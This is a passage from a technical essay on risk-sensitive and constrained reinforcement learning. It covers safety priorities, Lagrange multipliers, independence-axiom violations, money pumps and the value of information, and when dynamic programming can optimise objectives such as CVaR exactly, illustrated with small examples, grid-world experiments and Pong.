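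Hausner's theorem does not determine how many priority levels an agent needs. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* gives a condition, called Safety First, under which two are enough. It requires one outcome to be so bad that any lottery with a positive chance of it, however small, is worse than every lottery without it. If continuity still holds among the safe lotteries, the agent first maximises the probability of safety and then the expected utility of the safe outcomes. The disaster has utility $(-1, 0)$ and ends the episode. A safe step $t$ that does not end the episode gives

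$$u(t \cdot h) = \bigl(u_1(h),\; (1 + u_1(h))\,r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u_2(h)\bigr).$$

For a lottery over the rest of the episode, $1 + u_1$ is the probability that no disaster occurs, so a reward counts only in episodes without a disaster.

Suppose the can-collecting robot's owner regards a dead battery as the disaster. With one step left and a low battery, searching is worth $(-0.1, 0.9)$. With two steps left, searching twice is worth

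$$0.9 \times (-0.1,\; 0.9 + 0.9) + 0.1 \times (-1, 0) = (-0.19,\; 1.62).$$

Recharging and then searching is worth $(0, 1)$, so the robot recharges. It would recharge even if the battery died only once in a billion searches and each successful search found a million cans.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* acknowledges that strict priorities suit only objectives that an agent should never trade off. If safety is the top priority and nearly every action affects it a little, exact ties are rare and the second objective hardly matters. Some algorithms therefore accept any policy whose top-priority value is close enough to the best, which turns the priority into a constraint.

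*Beyond Scalar Rewards* proves that if every objective is discounted, lexicographic problems, like ordinary ones, have a policy that is best from every state and never randomises. The proof does not cover the two-level safety rewards, because the probability of safety is undiscounted. In a task with a fixed number of steps, though, the agent can still work backwards from the last step.

### Limits on averages

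A constrained problem maximises one expected return while keeping others at or above set limits. Suppose the agent maximises average profit and must keep average safety at or above 0. Write each lottery's averages as (profit, safety). The agent prefers $(1, 0)$ to $(5, -1)$ because the second breaks the safety limit. Mixing each lottery evenly with $(0, 1)$ gives $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(2.5, 0)$. Both mixtures respect the limit and the second has the higher average profit, so the preference reverses, which violates independence.

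The order flips because the extra safety in the shared half makes up for the shortfall in the other half. The same thing happens in the Space Traders task, where the best route home from planet B depends on how many ships fail to reach it.

Continuity fails too. The agent prefers $(1, 0)$ to $(0.5, 0)$, and $(0.5, 0)$ to $(5, -1)$. Any mixture of $(1, 0)$ and $(5, -1)$ that gives $(5, -1)$ positive probability has negative average safety, so it is worse than $(0.5, 0)$. If $(5, -1)$ has zero probability, the mixture is just $(1, 0)$, which is better than $(0.5, 0)$. So no mixture is exactly as good as $(0.5, 0)$. Bowling and colleagues use a two-step environment to show that constrained problems can violate both axioms.

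A limit of zero on the probability of disaster is different because safety in one branch cannot make up for any risk in another. When a completely safe policy exists, such a limit selects the same policy as Safety First. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* illustrates this with an agent that must take a short path to a target, where the direct route crosses an unsafe region. The agent goes around the region under a limit of zero or a strict priority for safety, but cuts through it under a looser limit or a penalty on risk.

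### Why a Lagrange multiplier is not enough

The standard way to solve a constrained problem is to add the constrained quantity to the reward, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. The agent then maximises profit plus $\lambda$ times safety. No $\lambda$ can reproduce the reversal above, because ranking $(1,0)$ above $(5,-1)$ requires $\lambda > 4$, while ranking $(2.5, 0)$ above $(0.5, 0.5)$ requires $\lambda < 4$.

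*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) shows that even the right multiplier may not lead to the right policy. In a simplified version of the paper's example, only the first step counts. An agent that starts on the left gets a profit and safety of $(0, 0)$ if it stays and $(1, -1)$ if it moves right. An agent that starts on the right gets $(1, 1)$. Average safety must again be at least 0.

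If every episode starts on the left, the agent must stay. If at most half start there, it can always move. If three quarters start there, the best policy is to move with probability 1/3, which gives an average profit of 0.5 and an average safety of exactly 0. Always staying earns 0.25, while always moving breaks the safety limit. The best action on the left therefore depends on how often episodes start on the right, and the best policy may have to randomise.

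With a multiplier $\lambda$, moving is worth $1 - \lambda$ and staying is worth 0. The agent always moves if $\lambda$ is below 1 and always stays if it is above 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the two actions are equally good, so every policy is optimal, including the one that solves the constrained problem, the one that breaks the limit and the one that earns half as much. Szepesvári's argument against scalarisation is that an ordinary decision process always has an optimal policy that does not randomise, so solving it with the correct multiplier may return a policy that does not solve the constrained problem.

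Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy breaks even on average against an opponent who picks each move with probability 1/3, but only the uniform strategy leaves the opponent no way to profit by changing strategy. Likewise, the policy must be one for which no other $\lambda$ would lower the combined score minus $\lambda$ times the limit. If $\lambda$ is positive, the policy must therefore meet the limit exactly.

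Learning algorithms can find such a policy by adjusting $\lambda$ during learning, raising it when the policy breaks the limit and lowering it when the policy is within the limit. Szepesvári argues that $\lambda$ must change faster than the policy, the opposite of what most papers did at the time. In a small simulation where the best probability of an action was 1/2, the policy settled at 1/2 when $\lambda$ changed faster, but kept swinging between always and never taking the action when $\lambda$ changed more slowly. Convergence was slow even with the faster $\lambda$, and Szepesvári had not seen a complete proof that the approach works in general.

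*Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs* places constrained problems in a wider class of goals, defined by how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. It shows that no fixed reward for states and actions can express these goals in general. It, too, treats the problem as a game, in which the reward changes in response to the agent's policy.

Constrained problems with a known model are still easy to solve when the agent may randomise and all the returns have the same discount. The average returns are linear in the discounted frequencies of states and actions, so a linear program can find the best frequencies and hence the policy. Szepesvári notes that a designer may want to avoid randomness because it makes decisions harder to explain and reproduce. But even checking whether a memoryless policy without randomness can meet the limits is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm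 is fast on all large cases. The proof turns the search for a route that visits every point in a network exactly once into a constrained problem.

### Goals and the axioms they break

In the table, "none" means that a goal satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The entries for nonlinear $u$ describe the general case.

| Goal | What it breaks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of expected returns | none | Averaging before or after combining gives the same result |
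| Curved utility of the return, or ESR with nonlinear $u$ | none, but usually additivity over time | The value of a reward depends on the running total |
| Exponential certainty equivalent, applied again at every discounted step | reduction of compound lotteries, if outcomes are returns | The time at which uncertainty resolves affects the value |
| Mean minus variance, CVaR or EVaR | independence | An outcome's contribution depends on the rest of the lottery |
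| VaR | independence and continuity | The value can jump when a probability crosses the chosen level |
| Weighted, rank-dependent or risk-weighted utility | independence | An outcome's weight depends on the other outcomes |
| SER with nonlinear $u$, including geometric averages | independence | Good averages in one branch can offset poor ones in another |
| Pareto dominance over expected returns | completeness | Some policies are better on one objective and worse on another |
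| Majority vote among three objectives | transitivity | Pairwise majorities can form a cycle |
| Lexicographic ordering | continuity | No gain on a lower objective offsets a loss on a higher one |
| Limit on an average | independence and continuity | A surplus in one branch can offset a shortfall in another, and a lottery's rank drops abruptly at the limit |

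## Changed plans, sure losses and refused information

An agent that makes only one choice can violate independence without visible harm, because it gets whichever lottery it likes best. Problems arise when an agent makes several choices in sequence. By the time it acts, chance may have removed part of the lottery it considered when planning, and its preference between the remaining options may have changed. The main arguments for the independence axiom concern what such an agent does next.

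### A plan that the agent abandons

Suppose an agent watches a fair coin toss. On tails it receives 2. On heads it chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble with an even chance of −1 or 2. It ranks lotteries by CVaR, here the average outcome in the worst half of cases. CVaR reversed its ranking of these same lotteries in the earlier example, but now the mixing happens over time, with the coin toss coming before the choice.

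Before the toss, the plan to take the sure 0 if the coin lands heads scores 0, and the plan to gamble scores 0.5, so the agent prefers to gamble. After heads, the agent can no longer get the 2 for tails. The sure 0 still scores 0, but the gamble now scores −1, so the agent takes the sure 0. It changes its plan even though it knew from the start that it would face this choice if the coin landed heads. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency.

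A trader can profit from an agent that changes its plan partway through. If the agent holds a ticket for the safe plan, the trader can offer to swap it for a ticket for the risky plan, for a fee of 0.1. The swap raises the agent's score from 0 to 0.4, so the agent pays. If the coin then lands heads, the trader offers to swap the ticket back for another 0.1. The agent would score −0.2 by swapping back and −1.1 by keeping the risky plan, so it pays again.

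| Coin | Keeping the safe plan | Making both trades |
|---|---|---|
| Tails | 2 | 1.9 |
| Heads | 0 | −0.2 |

The agent is worse off however the coin lands. The trader could charge almost 0.5 for the first exchange and almost 1 for the second.

This agent is naive in that it picks the plan that looks best now without considering whether it will follow through. Even if it knows about both offers in advance, it accepts the first because it expects to turn down the second, and then accepts the second too.

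### Hammond's argument

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond derived independence from three assumptions about rules that specify which moves are acceptable at every choice in a decision tree. He later summarised the result in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*.

Consequentialism requires the rule to lead to the same lotteries in any two trees that make the same lotteries available. Consistency in subtrees requires the rule to recommend the same moves at each choice as it would if the subtree starting there were the whole problem. An unrestricted domain means the rule covers every finite tree in which all chance events have positive probability.

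The derivation of independence uses a tree that leads with probability $p$ to a choice between $A$ and $B$ and otherwise gives $C$. By consistency, $A$ is acceptable at that choice exactly when it would be acceptable in a plain choice between $A$ and $B$. From the start of the tree, the available lotteries are $pA + (1-p)C$ and $pB + (1-p)C$, and by consequentialism the agent must choose between them as if offered both directly. So $pA + (1-p)C$ is acceptable exactly when $A$ is, as independence requires. The unrestricted domain ensures that the rule covers this tree for every $A$, $B$, $C$ and positive $p$. If $p$ could be zero, both mixtures would be $C$, and the agent would have to be indifferent between all lotteries.

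Hammond proves that the three premises also imply completeness and transitivity, and that adding continuity gives expected utility. Completeness needs little argument because the rule must always allow some move, so an agent that cannot compare two options and picks one arbitrarily looks indifferent between them.

An agent that reapplies CVaR at each choice satisfies consistency in subtrees but violates consequentialism. It ends up with the risky plan if it must choose before the toss and the safe plan if it chooses afterwards, although the same two lotteries are available either way. An agent that always carries out its original plan satisfies consequentialism but violates consistency in subtrees, because on heads it takes a gamble that it would refuse if offered that choice on its own.

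A designer could instead reject the unrestricted domain. A robot built for one environment may never face a tree in which its preferences reverse, so it would never abandon a plan. But the designer has to check this for each environment. Hammond himself wrote that his arguments do not "really justify" Bayesian rationality, but indicate that rival theories must explain how to make decisions in sequence.

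Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, restates the argument in terms of regret that follows from a mistake the agent could have foreseen, rather than from bad luck. Hammond borrows an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, who had noticed that his own answers to Allais's questions violated independence. A man buying a car for \$2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, because a total of \$2,228.41 seems hardly more, but then realises that if he already had the car, he would never spend \$93.85 on a radio.

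Hammond proves that an agent can avoid predictable regret in every tree only if its preferences satisfy independence. In the CVaR tree, the agent regrets the safe plan when it evaluates its options at the start and the gamble when it evaluates them after heads, so neither choice avoids regret.

### A pump that works despite foresight

An agent with foresight avoids the trader's first scheme. It predicts that on heads it would pay to change back, so accepting the first trade would leave it with 1.9 or −0.2. Accepting therefore scores −0.2, while keeping the safe plan scores 0. Decision theorists call such an agent sophisticated. It works out its last choice first, then treats that choice as fixed when making the earlier ones, a method known as backward induction.

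Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts that falling for a scheme does not show that an agent is irrational if the scheme works only on agents that do not know what is coming. His own scheme works on agents that know the whole tree. Suppose the agent now holds the risky plan, and if the coin lands heads, the trader will offer to exchange the gamble for a sure 0 without a fee. The agent foresees that it would accept, which would leave it with the safe plan, worth 0. Before the toss, the trader also offers to cancel the later exchange for a fee of 0.1. Paying the fee secures the risky plan and a score of 0.4, so the agent pays. It could have kept the same plan without paying the fee by turning down both offers, but it knows that it would accept the exchange.

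Gustafsson sets out the argument's assumptions. An agent that strictly prefers one option to another will pay at least some small amount to get the preferred option. The agent uses backward induction, at least at choices it can reach without having made a mistake. A rational agent that knows the whole decision problem never pays an exploiter for something it could have kept for free. Which choices are rational at any point depends only on the part of the decision tree still ahead, a condition Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. If certain preferences force an agent to act irrationally in one possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

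One defence of the sophisticated agent is that it never really had the free option, because at the start it cannot make its later self turn down the exchange. On this view, 0.1 is a fair price for the best result it can secure. Gustafsson agrees that paying is rational given the agent's preferences, but blames those preferences for putting the free option out of reach. Gustafsson's reply depends heavily on separability, since an agent that could act on its earlier plan would have no reason to pay.

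The last premise is also open to dispute. In comments on a post by Stuart Armstrong, discussed below, one reader objects that people in Allais experiments make single choices and nobody offers them a series of trades. Gustafsson's argument requires only that such a situation be possible, so the objection does not refute it, but it does suggest that the practical harm depends on how often an agent faces such decision trees.

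Gustafsson gives a separate scheme for people who make the Allais choices. Suppose someone holds a ticket that gives option C on heads and option B on tails. After the toss, they would pay a little to exchange C for D, or B for A. But the original ticket gives a 5 per cent chance of \$5 million, a 50 per cent chance of \$1 million and a 45 per cent chance of nothing, and so does a ticket that gives D on heads and A on tails. They would therefore be paying for exchanges that leave their overall chances unchanged. If they foresee this, they will pay a smaller fee before the toss to prevent the exchanges, and end up with the original ticket but less money.

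Both schemes require a strict reversal, but the axiom also forbids an agent to prefer $A$ to $B$ while being indifferent between their mixtures with $C$. Gustafsson handles this case by making $A$ slightly worse, but still preferred to $B$. If this also makes the mixture containing $A$ worse, the agent now prefers the mixture containing $B$, and the reversal is strict.

CVaR does not satisfy the condition in the last step. It ranks a sure 3 above a sure 2, but it scores an even chance of 3 or 0 the same as an even chance of 2 or 0, because the worst half of each gamble contains only zeros. Lowering the 3 to 2.9 in the first gamble therefore doesn't change its score. The agent avoids Gustafsson's extension of the argument only because it is indifferent to losing money in the better half of cases.

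### Paying not to know

The sophisticated agent can incur a loss even without a trader. Suppose it must choose between a safe and a risky action whose outcomes differ only if a coin lands heads, and it may look at the coin first. If it does not look, it chooses the risky action and scores 0.5. If it looks, it will choose the safe action on heads, so the plan to look scores 0 when evaluated beforehand. The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.5 to avoid learning how the coin landed. A robot with this objective and a sensor that reads the coin would have a reason to switch the sensor off.

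In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximises expected utility never has such a reason, provided that the information is free and affects nothing except the agent's choice. Let $U(a \mid s)$ be the expected utility of action $a$ after the agent learns $s$. Then

$$\sum_s P(s)\, \max_a U(a \mid s) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_s P(s)\, U(a \mid s).$$

The left side is the value of learning before choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing first. An informed agent can still take the action it would have taken without the information, and it switches only where another action is better. Each improvement raises the total because the value of a plan is the weighted sum of its values in the branches. The CVaR of a plan is not such a sum. Switching from the gamble to the sure 0 raises the score on heads from −1 to 0 but lowers the score of the whole plan from 0.5 to 0.

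Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues that every violation of independence leads to aversion to information in some choice. The coin example shows how this works for a strict reversal. Suppose an agent prefers $A$ to $B$ but prefers $pB + (1-p)C$ to $pA + (1-p)C$. If it decides before learning whether $C$ will occur, it gets the mixture it prefers. If it learns first, it chooses $A$ when $C$ does not occur, and so gets the mixture it likes less.

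Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, points out that Wakker's argument assumes that the agent can compare all lotteries and that compound lotteries reduce to single-stage ones. The argument doesn't cover an agent that enjoys suspense, which may refuse information for a different reason.

The argument also assumes that the agent, once informed, does whatever it then prefers. If it could learn how the coin landed and still gamble on heads, the information would not harm it.

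### Sticking to the plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute agents in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A resolute agent chooses the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if it would later choose differently without a plan. In the CVaR tree, it adopts the risky plan and gambles on heads. It pays no trader, and it has no reason to avoid information because it can plan to ignore it. Judged from the start, it scores 0.5, while a sophisticated agent that cannot commit itself scores 0.

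Resolute choice violates consistency in subtrees and Decision-Tree Separability. McClennen's chapter *Consequentialist constructions* finds that Hammond's framework is closely related to four conditions, including separability. The drawback of violating separability is that, if the coin lands heads, the agent accepts a gamble that scores −1 although a sure 0 is available.

Gustafsson asks what the agent is supposed to prefer at that moment. If it still prefers the sure 0, it acts against its all-things-considered preference. If adopting the plan changed its preferences, it avoided the loss only by giving up the preferences in dispute, which does little to defend them. If adopting the plan made it unable to deviate, it had an option to commit itself that the original tree did not contain, and that option might have a downside.

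Gustafsson argues that any wish the agent has to keep to its plans belongs among its ordinary preferences, and that a past decision is not by itself a reason to act in a certain way now. Following the plan only when the agent does not prefer to deviate doesn't help either, because this agent prefers to deviate if the coin lands heads.

*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that the case against agents that violate independence fails whether they care about the spread of a lottery for its own sake or only as a means to good outcomes. If an agent cares about spread for its own sake, its costly choices may serve its ends, and we cannot show that those choices are irrational. If it cares about spread only as a means, it can avoid the costly choices without adopting preferences that satisfy independence.

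Much of this debate is about a person who deliberates again at each choice, which many reinforcement learning agents don't do. The designer searches for the policy with the best CVaR over whole episodes, and the program then runs that policy unchanged. When the coin lands heads, the program takes the gamble because its policy specifies that action. A policy fixed at the start therefore amounts to resolute choice, with the designer doing the planning. Gustafsson's objection that commitment is an extra option is weaker here, because the designer has that option and usually gives up nothing by taking it.

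Such a program can even maximise a single expected utility by minimising the average shortfall below a fixed target $z$. If it keeps the target that was best at the start, 2, it still prefers the gamble on heads.

The post *On The Independence Axiom* claims that dropping independence does not make an agent exploitable. It cites work on updateless agents, which follow the policy that looked best before they learned anything. The claim is right about agents that carry out such a policy but wrong about agents that apply CVaR afresh at each choice. A designer can accidentally turn the first kind into the second. If the program recomputes its best plan mid-episode with a new target, it becomes naive and abandons the gamble. Where an episode begins matters for the same reason. If it begins after the coin has landed heads, the best policy is to take the sure 0.

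### Risks already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, denies that the agent's preference has to change on heads at all. On his view, an agent that has come through the toss has borne a risk, and that risk can still affect what it wants. If $C$ is the sure 2 that it would have received on tails, the agent on heads should value an option $X$ by

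$$V\bigl(\tfrac{1}{2}X + \tfrac{1}{2}C\bigr).$$

The gamble then scores 0.5 and the sure 0 scores 0, as they did at the start. The agent wants to carry out its plan, so the trader has nothing to sell it, and the agent has no reason to hide the coin.

In Machina's best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children. She prefers a fair draw to giving the treat to either child outright, as in Diamond's coin toss. When the losing child asks for another toss, she refuses because that child has already had a fair chance. Her refusal does not seem inconsistent, even though she would have agreed to toss a coin if there had been no earlier toss.

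Machina's agent behaves like a resolute agent and rejects the same premises, consistency in subtrees and Decision-Tree Separability. Gustafsson objects that a resolute agent acts against its own preference. This objection does not apply to Machina's agent, which prefers the gamble when it takes it. But Gustafsson also regards options that are no longer available as sunk costs, which he thinks should not affect the choice between those that remain. Hammond (2022) lists Machina's 1989 paper among work on preferences that his theorem excludes.

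The drawback of Machina's approach is that the agent must remember what it would have received in branches that can no longer occur. If tails had given 0 instead of 2, the risky plan would score −0.5 and the safe plan 0, so on heads the agent would take the sure 0. Two robots with the same options and prospects may therefore act differently because of an amount that neither can now receive. Someone also has to decide how far back the memory should go, since the agent may have taken risks before this toss.

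### Many bets

Stuart Armstrong's post *Expected utility without the independence axiom* argues that an agent that rejects independence will still behave much like an expected-utility maximiser if it faces many bets and considers them together. Armstrong fixes a utility scale in advance and replaces independence with two weaker conditions. First, the agent must not be risk-loving, so a lottery with a positive mean is never better than receiving that mean for certain. Second, a lottery whose standard deviation is small enough relative to its mean must be worth nearly its mean. More exactly, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$ such that any lottery with mean $\mu > 0$ and standard deviation below $\delta\mu$ is better than receiving $(1-\varepsilon)\mu$ for certain.

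Suppose the agent will be offered $n$ independent bets, each with mean $\beta > 0$ and standard deviation below $K$. If it accepts them all, the total has mean $n\beta$ and standard deviation below $K\sqrt{n}$. The standard deviation shrinks relative to the mean as $n$ grows, so for large $n$ the total is worth more than $(1-\varepsilon)n\beta$ to the agent. If the agent refused more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the bets, the mean would be at most $(1-\varepsilon)n\beta$, and so would the value to the agent. It must therefore accept nearly all of them.

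CVaR over the worst half of cases satisfies both conditions if the utility scale is the return, because it always lies between the mean and one standard deviation below it. The earlier gamble, with an even chance of −1 or 2, scores −1 when taken once. Six is the smallest number of these bets for which taking all of them is better than taking none, and a hundred together score about 38, compared with a mean of 50.

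Armstrong's result is not specific to agents that break independence, and some agents that satisfy the axiom behave less like maximisers of the average return. An agent with exponential utility and $k = -1$ values each bet at −0.36 whatever its running total, so it refuses all hundred bets.

The result also assumes that the agent can commit to a plan for the whole series. Suppose a sophisticated CVaR agent learns the outcome of each bet before deciding on the next. At the last bet, its running total adds the same amount to both options, so it refuses that bet whatever has happened before. Knowing this, it treats the ninety-ninth bet as the last and refuses it too, and by the same reasoning it refuses every earlier bet. It ends with 0, and at the start it would pay up to about 38 to be bound to accept all hundred bets. A resolute agent can accept them all without paying anything.

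The bets must also be independent of one another. If a single coin decided all hundred, the total would be −100 or 200, and even a resolute agent would refuse them because the total would be −100 in all of the worst half of cases.

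## Why dynamic programming needs independence

Dynamic programming is backward induction carried out by a program, and the CVaR agent that refuses a hundred favourable bets in a row plans the same way. With 10 states, 3 actions and 20 steps, there are $3^{200}$ policies that pick an action for each state and step, but a program that works backwards needs only 600 evaluations, one for each action in each state at each step.

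This shortcut assumes that the best choice in one state does not depend on what the agent would have received in another. Maximizing CVaR, here the average total over the worst half of cases, violates that assumption. Suppose a fair coin pays an agent 0 or 2, and the agent then chooses between a sure 1 and a gamble with an even chance of 0 or 3. A program that works backwards evaluates the second choice alone. It takes the sure 1 whatever the coin paid, because the sure 1 has a CVaR of 1 and the gamble has a CVaR of 0. The total is then 1 or 3, with a CVaR of 1.

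A better plan is to gamble after a 0 and take the sure 1 after a 2. The total is then 0 with probability 1/4 and 3 otherwise. Because the other branch ends at 3, the worst half of cases contains both of the gamble's results, and the CVaR is their average, 1.5. If the coin paid 0 on both sides, the worst half would contain only the gamble's zeros, and the sure 1 would be better.

### Two requirements for exact planning

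Marthe and colleagues worked out which objectives a program can optimise exactly in this way in every problem with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. To give the planner as much information as possible, they had it store the whole distribution of future returns for each state and action, an approach called distributional reinforcement learning. The planner then picks the action whose distribution has the highest score $s$ and passes that distribution back to the previous step. If this planner cannot optimise an objective exactly, no Bellman equation can.

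Two small decision trees show what $s$ must satisfy. The first is the tree that Hammond used, which leads with probability $p$ to a choice between $A$ and $B$ and otherwise gives $C$. The planner compares $A$ with $B$ and never looks at $C$, so it finds the best plan only if

$$s(A) \ge s(B) \quad \text{implies} \quad s\bigl(pA + (1-p)C\bigr) \ge s\bigl(pB + (1-p)C\bigr).$$

In the second tree, the agent receives a fixed reward $c$ and then chooses between $A$ and $B$. The planner ignores $c$, so it needs a translation property:

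$$s(A) \ge s(B) \quad \text{implies} \quad s(A + c) \ge s(B + c).$$

CVaR has the translation property but fails in the first tree, while the average of a square-root utility passes there without having that property.

The condition from the first tree is slightly weaker than the independence axiom, because it allows mixing to turn a strict preference into a tie. Marthe and colleagues state the strict version, but their tree proves only the weaker one. The two versions are equivalent for continuous objectives, whose score changes only a little when the distribution of returns changes a little. Any continuous objective that meets the weaker condition ranks lotteries by the average of some utility $f$.

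The translation property then determines the shape of $f$. Let $\phi(h)$ be the sure amount that is exactly as good as a fair coin flip between 0 and $h$. Adding $x$ to both options must keep them equally good, so for every $x$,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}f(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}f(x+h) = f\bigl(x + \phi(h)\bigr).$$

Differentiating twice with respect to $h$ and setting $h = 0$ gives

$$\tfrac{1}{4}f''(x) = \phi''(0)\,f'(x).$$

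The ratio $f''/f'$ is therefore the same at every $x$. The negative of this ratio is the Arrow-Pratt measure of risk aversion, which is constant only for linear and exponential utilities. So among continuous objectives, backward planning without extra memory is exact only for the mean and the exponential certainty equivalent.

VaR is not continuous, so this theorem does not cover it, but it fails in the first tree. Discounting rules out more objectives because the planner then works with $r + \gamma G'$, so preferences must stay the same when returns are scaled by $\gamma$ as well as when they are shifted by $r$. Exponential utility does not meet the scaling condition, as Marthe and colleagues note, which leaves only the mean.

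These limits apply to finding the best policy. Evaluating a given policy is easier. A program can compute the variance of its return exactly by working backwards with two numbers per state, the mean and the mean square. For CVaR, no fixed list of such numbers is known to be enough, but the program can approximate the distribution by $N$ quantiles. Marthe and colleagues bound the resulting error by

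$$\frac{H^2\Delta}{2\alpha N},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $\Delta$ is the range of a single reward. In a test with 70 steps and 1,000 quantiles, the error grew with the square of the number of steps, as the bound predicts, but was several times smaller than the bound.

### What the running total changes

Ávila Pires and colleagues include the running total of rewards in the state and apply the objective to past and future rewards together. Because the state now contains $c$, the planner can compare $A + c$ with $B + c$ directly and no longer needs the translation property.

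Dynamic programming still needs the condition from the first tree, which Ávila Pires and colleagues call indifference to mixtures. If one plan is at least as good as another from every combination of state and running total, it must also be at least as good when chance picks the starting combination. They prove that for any objective that lacks this property, there is a problem in which an agent can pick the best-looking action at every step, using the correct distribution of returns under an optimal policy, and still end up with a worse policy.

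Every expected utility is indifferent to mixtures. With a fixed number of steps and no discounting, a planner that tracks the running total can therefore optimise any utility of the total return, including its square root. With discounting, the utility must also satisfy the scaling condition given earlier for turning a utility into rewards.

Dynamic programming also needs some form of continuity when the problem never ends. Suppose utility is 1 if the discounted return is above zero and 0 otherwise. At each step, the agent can collect a reward of 1 and stop, or wait. Waiting once does not reduce the utility the agent can achieve, since any later reward still makes the return positive. Waiting therefore ties with collecting at every step, and an agent that always breaks the tie by waiting never collects anything. Ávila Pires and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring the objective to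 be Lipschitz, which limits how fast its value can change with the return distribution. They do not know whether a weaker requirement would be enough.

One objective meets the condition without being an expected utility. It scores a policy 1 if the total reward is certain not to be negative, and 0 otherwise. A certain 0 therefore scores 1, and a certain −1 scores 0. If each is mixed evenly with a certain −1, both mixtures score 0. Mixing has turned a strict preference into a tie, which the independence axiom forbids. But mixing never reverses a preference under this objective, so improving one branch never makes the whole plan worse, and backward planning works. Strictly speaking, dynamic programming therefore needs only half of the independence axiom.

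The planner needs the running total for this all-or-nothing objective, because an agent that starts from zero finds futures worth 0 and 1 equally acceptable, while an agent that has already lost 1 can accept only the future worth 1. Ávila Pires and colleagues' result on rewards implies that no reward can represent the objective, even when the state includes the total. They also prove that every Lipschitz objective that is indifferent to mixtures is an expected utility, so such exceptions need a sudden jump in the score.

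Remembering the past does not help with objectives that lack indifference to mixtures. Suppose the agent's returns should match a given distribution, such as a fair coin flip between 0 and 1. A certain 0 and a certain 1 are equally far from that distribution, but an even mixture of them matches it exactly. A planner that treats the two as interchangeable may pick 0 in every branch and fail to match the target distribution.

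### Experiments in small grids and Pong

Ávila Pires and colleagues built an agent called DηN by adding the running total to a standard deep-learning method that estimates the quantiles of the return. They first tested whether it could produce particular returns by minimising the average distance between the actual and target return. The test used a four-by-four grid in which one corner gave a reward of 2 and another gave −1. For targets of 7, 5, 3 and 1, the agent obtained average returns of 6.95, 4.98, 3.00 and 1.01 over 30 training runs. For a target of −8, it obtained −7.87. They used the same trained network for every target.

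Another grid shows how an agent can use the total to change course. One route had three cells that each gave a reward of 1.5 with probability 1/2, while safer routes gave a certain 3 before discounting. An agent that optimised the average of its best 1 per cent of cases started on the risky route and got close to the maximum of 4.5 about one time in eight, the highest possible rate. It finished with nothing only about 3 per cent of the time, compared with one time in eight for a policy that always stayed on that route. Once the first cell had given nothing, the agent could no longer reach the top return and every action looked equally good, so it moved at random and often ended up on a safer route.

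In the CVaR experiment, the agent chose a safe cell when $\alpha$ was small and took a risky route more often as $\alpha$ grew. But some episodes had a return of zero, which is a poor result for any $\alpha$. Ávila Pires and colleagues attribute this to errors in the estimated distribution, which gave the agent a bad starting target. No action then looked better than any other, and dividing by $\gamma$ at each step pushed the target further out of reach.

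Pong was a harder test. With a discount of 0.997 per step, a point scored after 25 seconds counts about a third as much as one scored at the start, so the researchers cut episodes to 25 seconds. The averages below come from 12 training runs.

| Desired discounted score | Average obtained |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 |
| 2 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 0.88 |
| 0 | −0.23 |
| −1 | −1.03 |
| −2 | −2.06 |
| −4 | −3.97 |

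Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that the agent had too little experience of high scores to reach 4. They could not reproduce these results without a technique they call stock editing, which reuses each recorded move with many different running totals. This is possible because the running total does not affect the game. The experiments show that the method can work in simple settings, but they include no comparison with other risk-averse agents.

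### Searching for the right target

The running total first entered this field as a way to optimise CVaR. In 2011, Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, reduced the problem to an ordinary decision process with a larger state. Their method uses the formula for CVaR as a maximum over targets $z$. Both the choice of policy and the choice of target are maximisations, so their order does not matter:

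$$\max_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \max_z \left\{ z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\min_\pi \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(z - X, 0)\bigr] \right\}.$$

The algorithm tries many targets. For each one, it finds the policy with the smallest average shortfall. To do so it adds to the state the amount $b$ that the agent still needs to reach the target. After the last step, the shortfall is $\max(b, 0)$. Before that,

$$W_t(s, b) = \min_a \sum_{s', r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\, W_{t+1}(s', b - r),$$

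where $W_t(s,b)$ is the smallest average shortfall from step $t$ on. With discounting, the new amount is $(b - r)/\gamma$.

In the earlier example, a coin pays 0 or 2, and the agent then chooses between a sure 1 and an even chance of 0 or 3. With a target of 3, the agent still needs 3 if the coin pays 0. The sure 1 would leave a shortfall of 2, while the gamble would leave 1.5 on average, so the agent gambles. If the coin pays 2, the agent needs only 1 more and takes the sure 1. The average shortfall across both coin outcomes is 0.75, so the score at $\alpha = 0.5$ is $3 - 0.75/0.5 = 1.5$.

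| Target | After 0 | After 2 | Average shortfall | Score at $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sure 1 | either | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | either | either | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | gamble | sure 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 4 | gamble | either | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| 5 | gamble | gamble | 2.5 | 0 |

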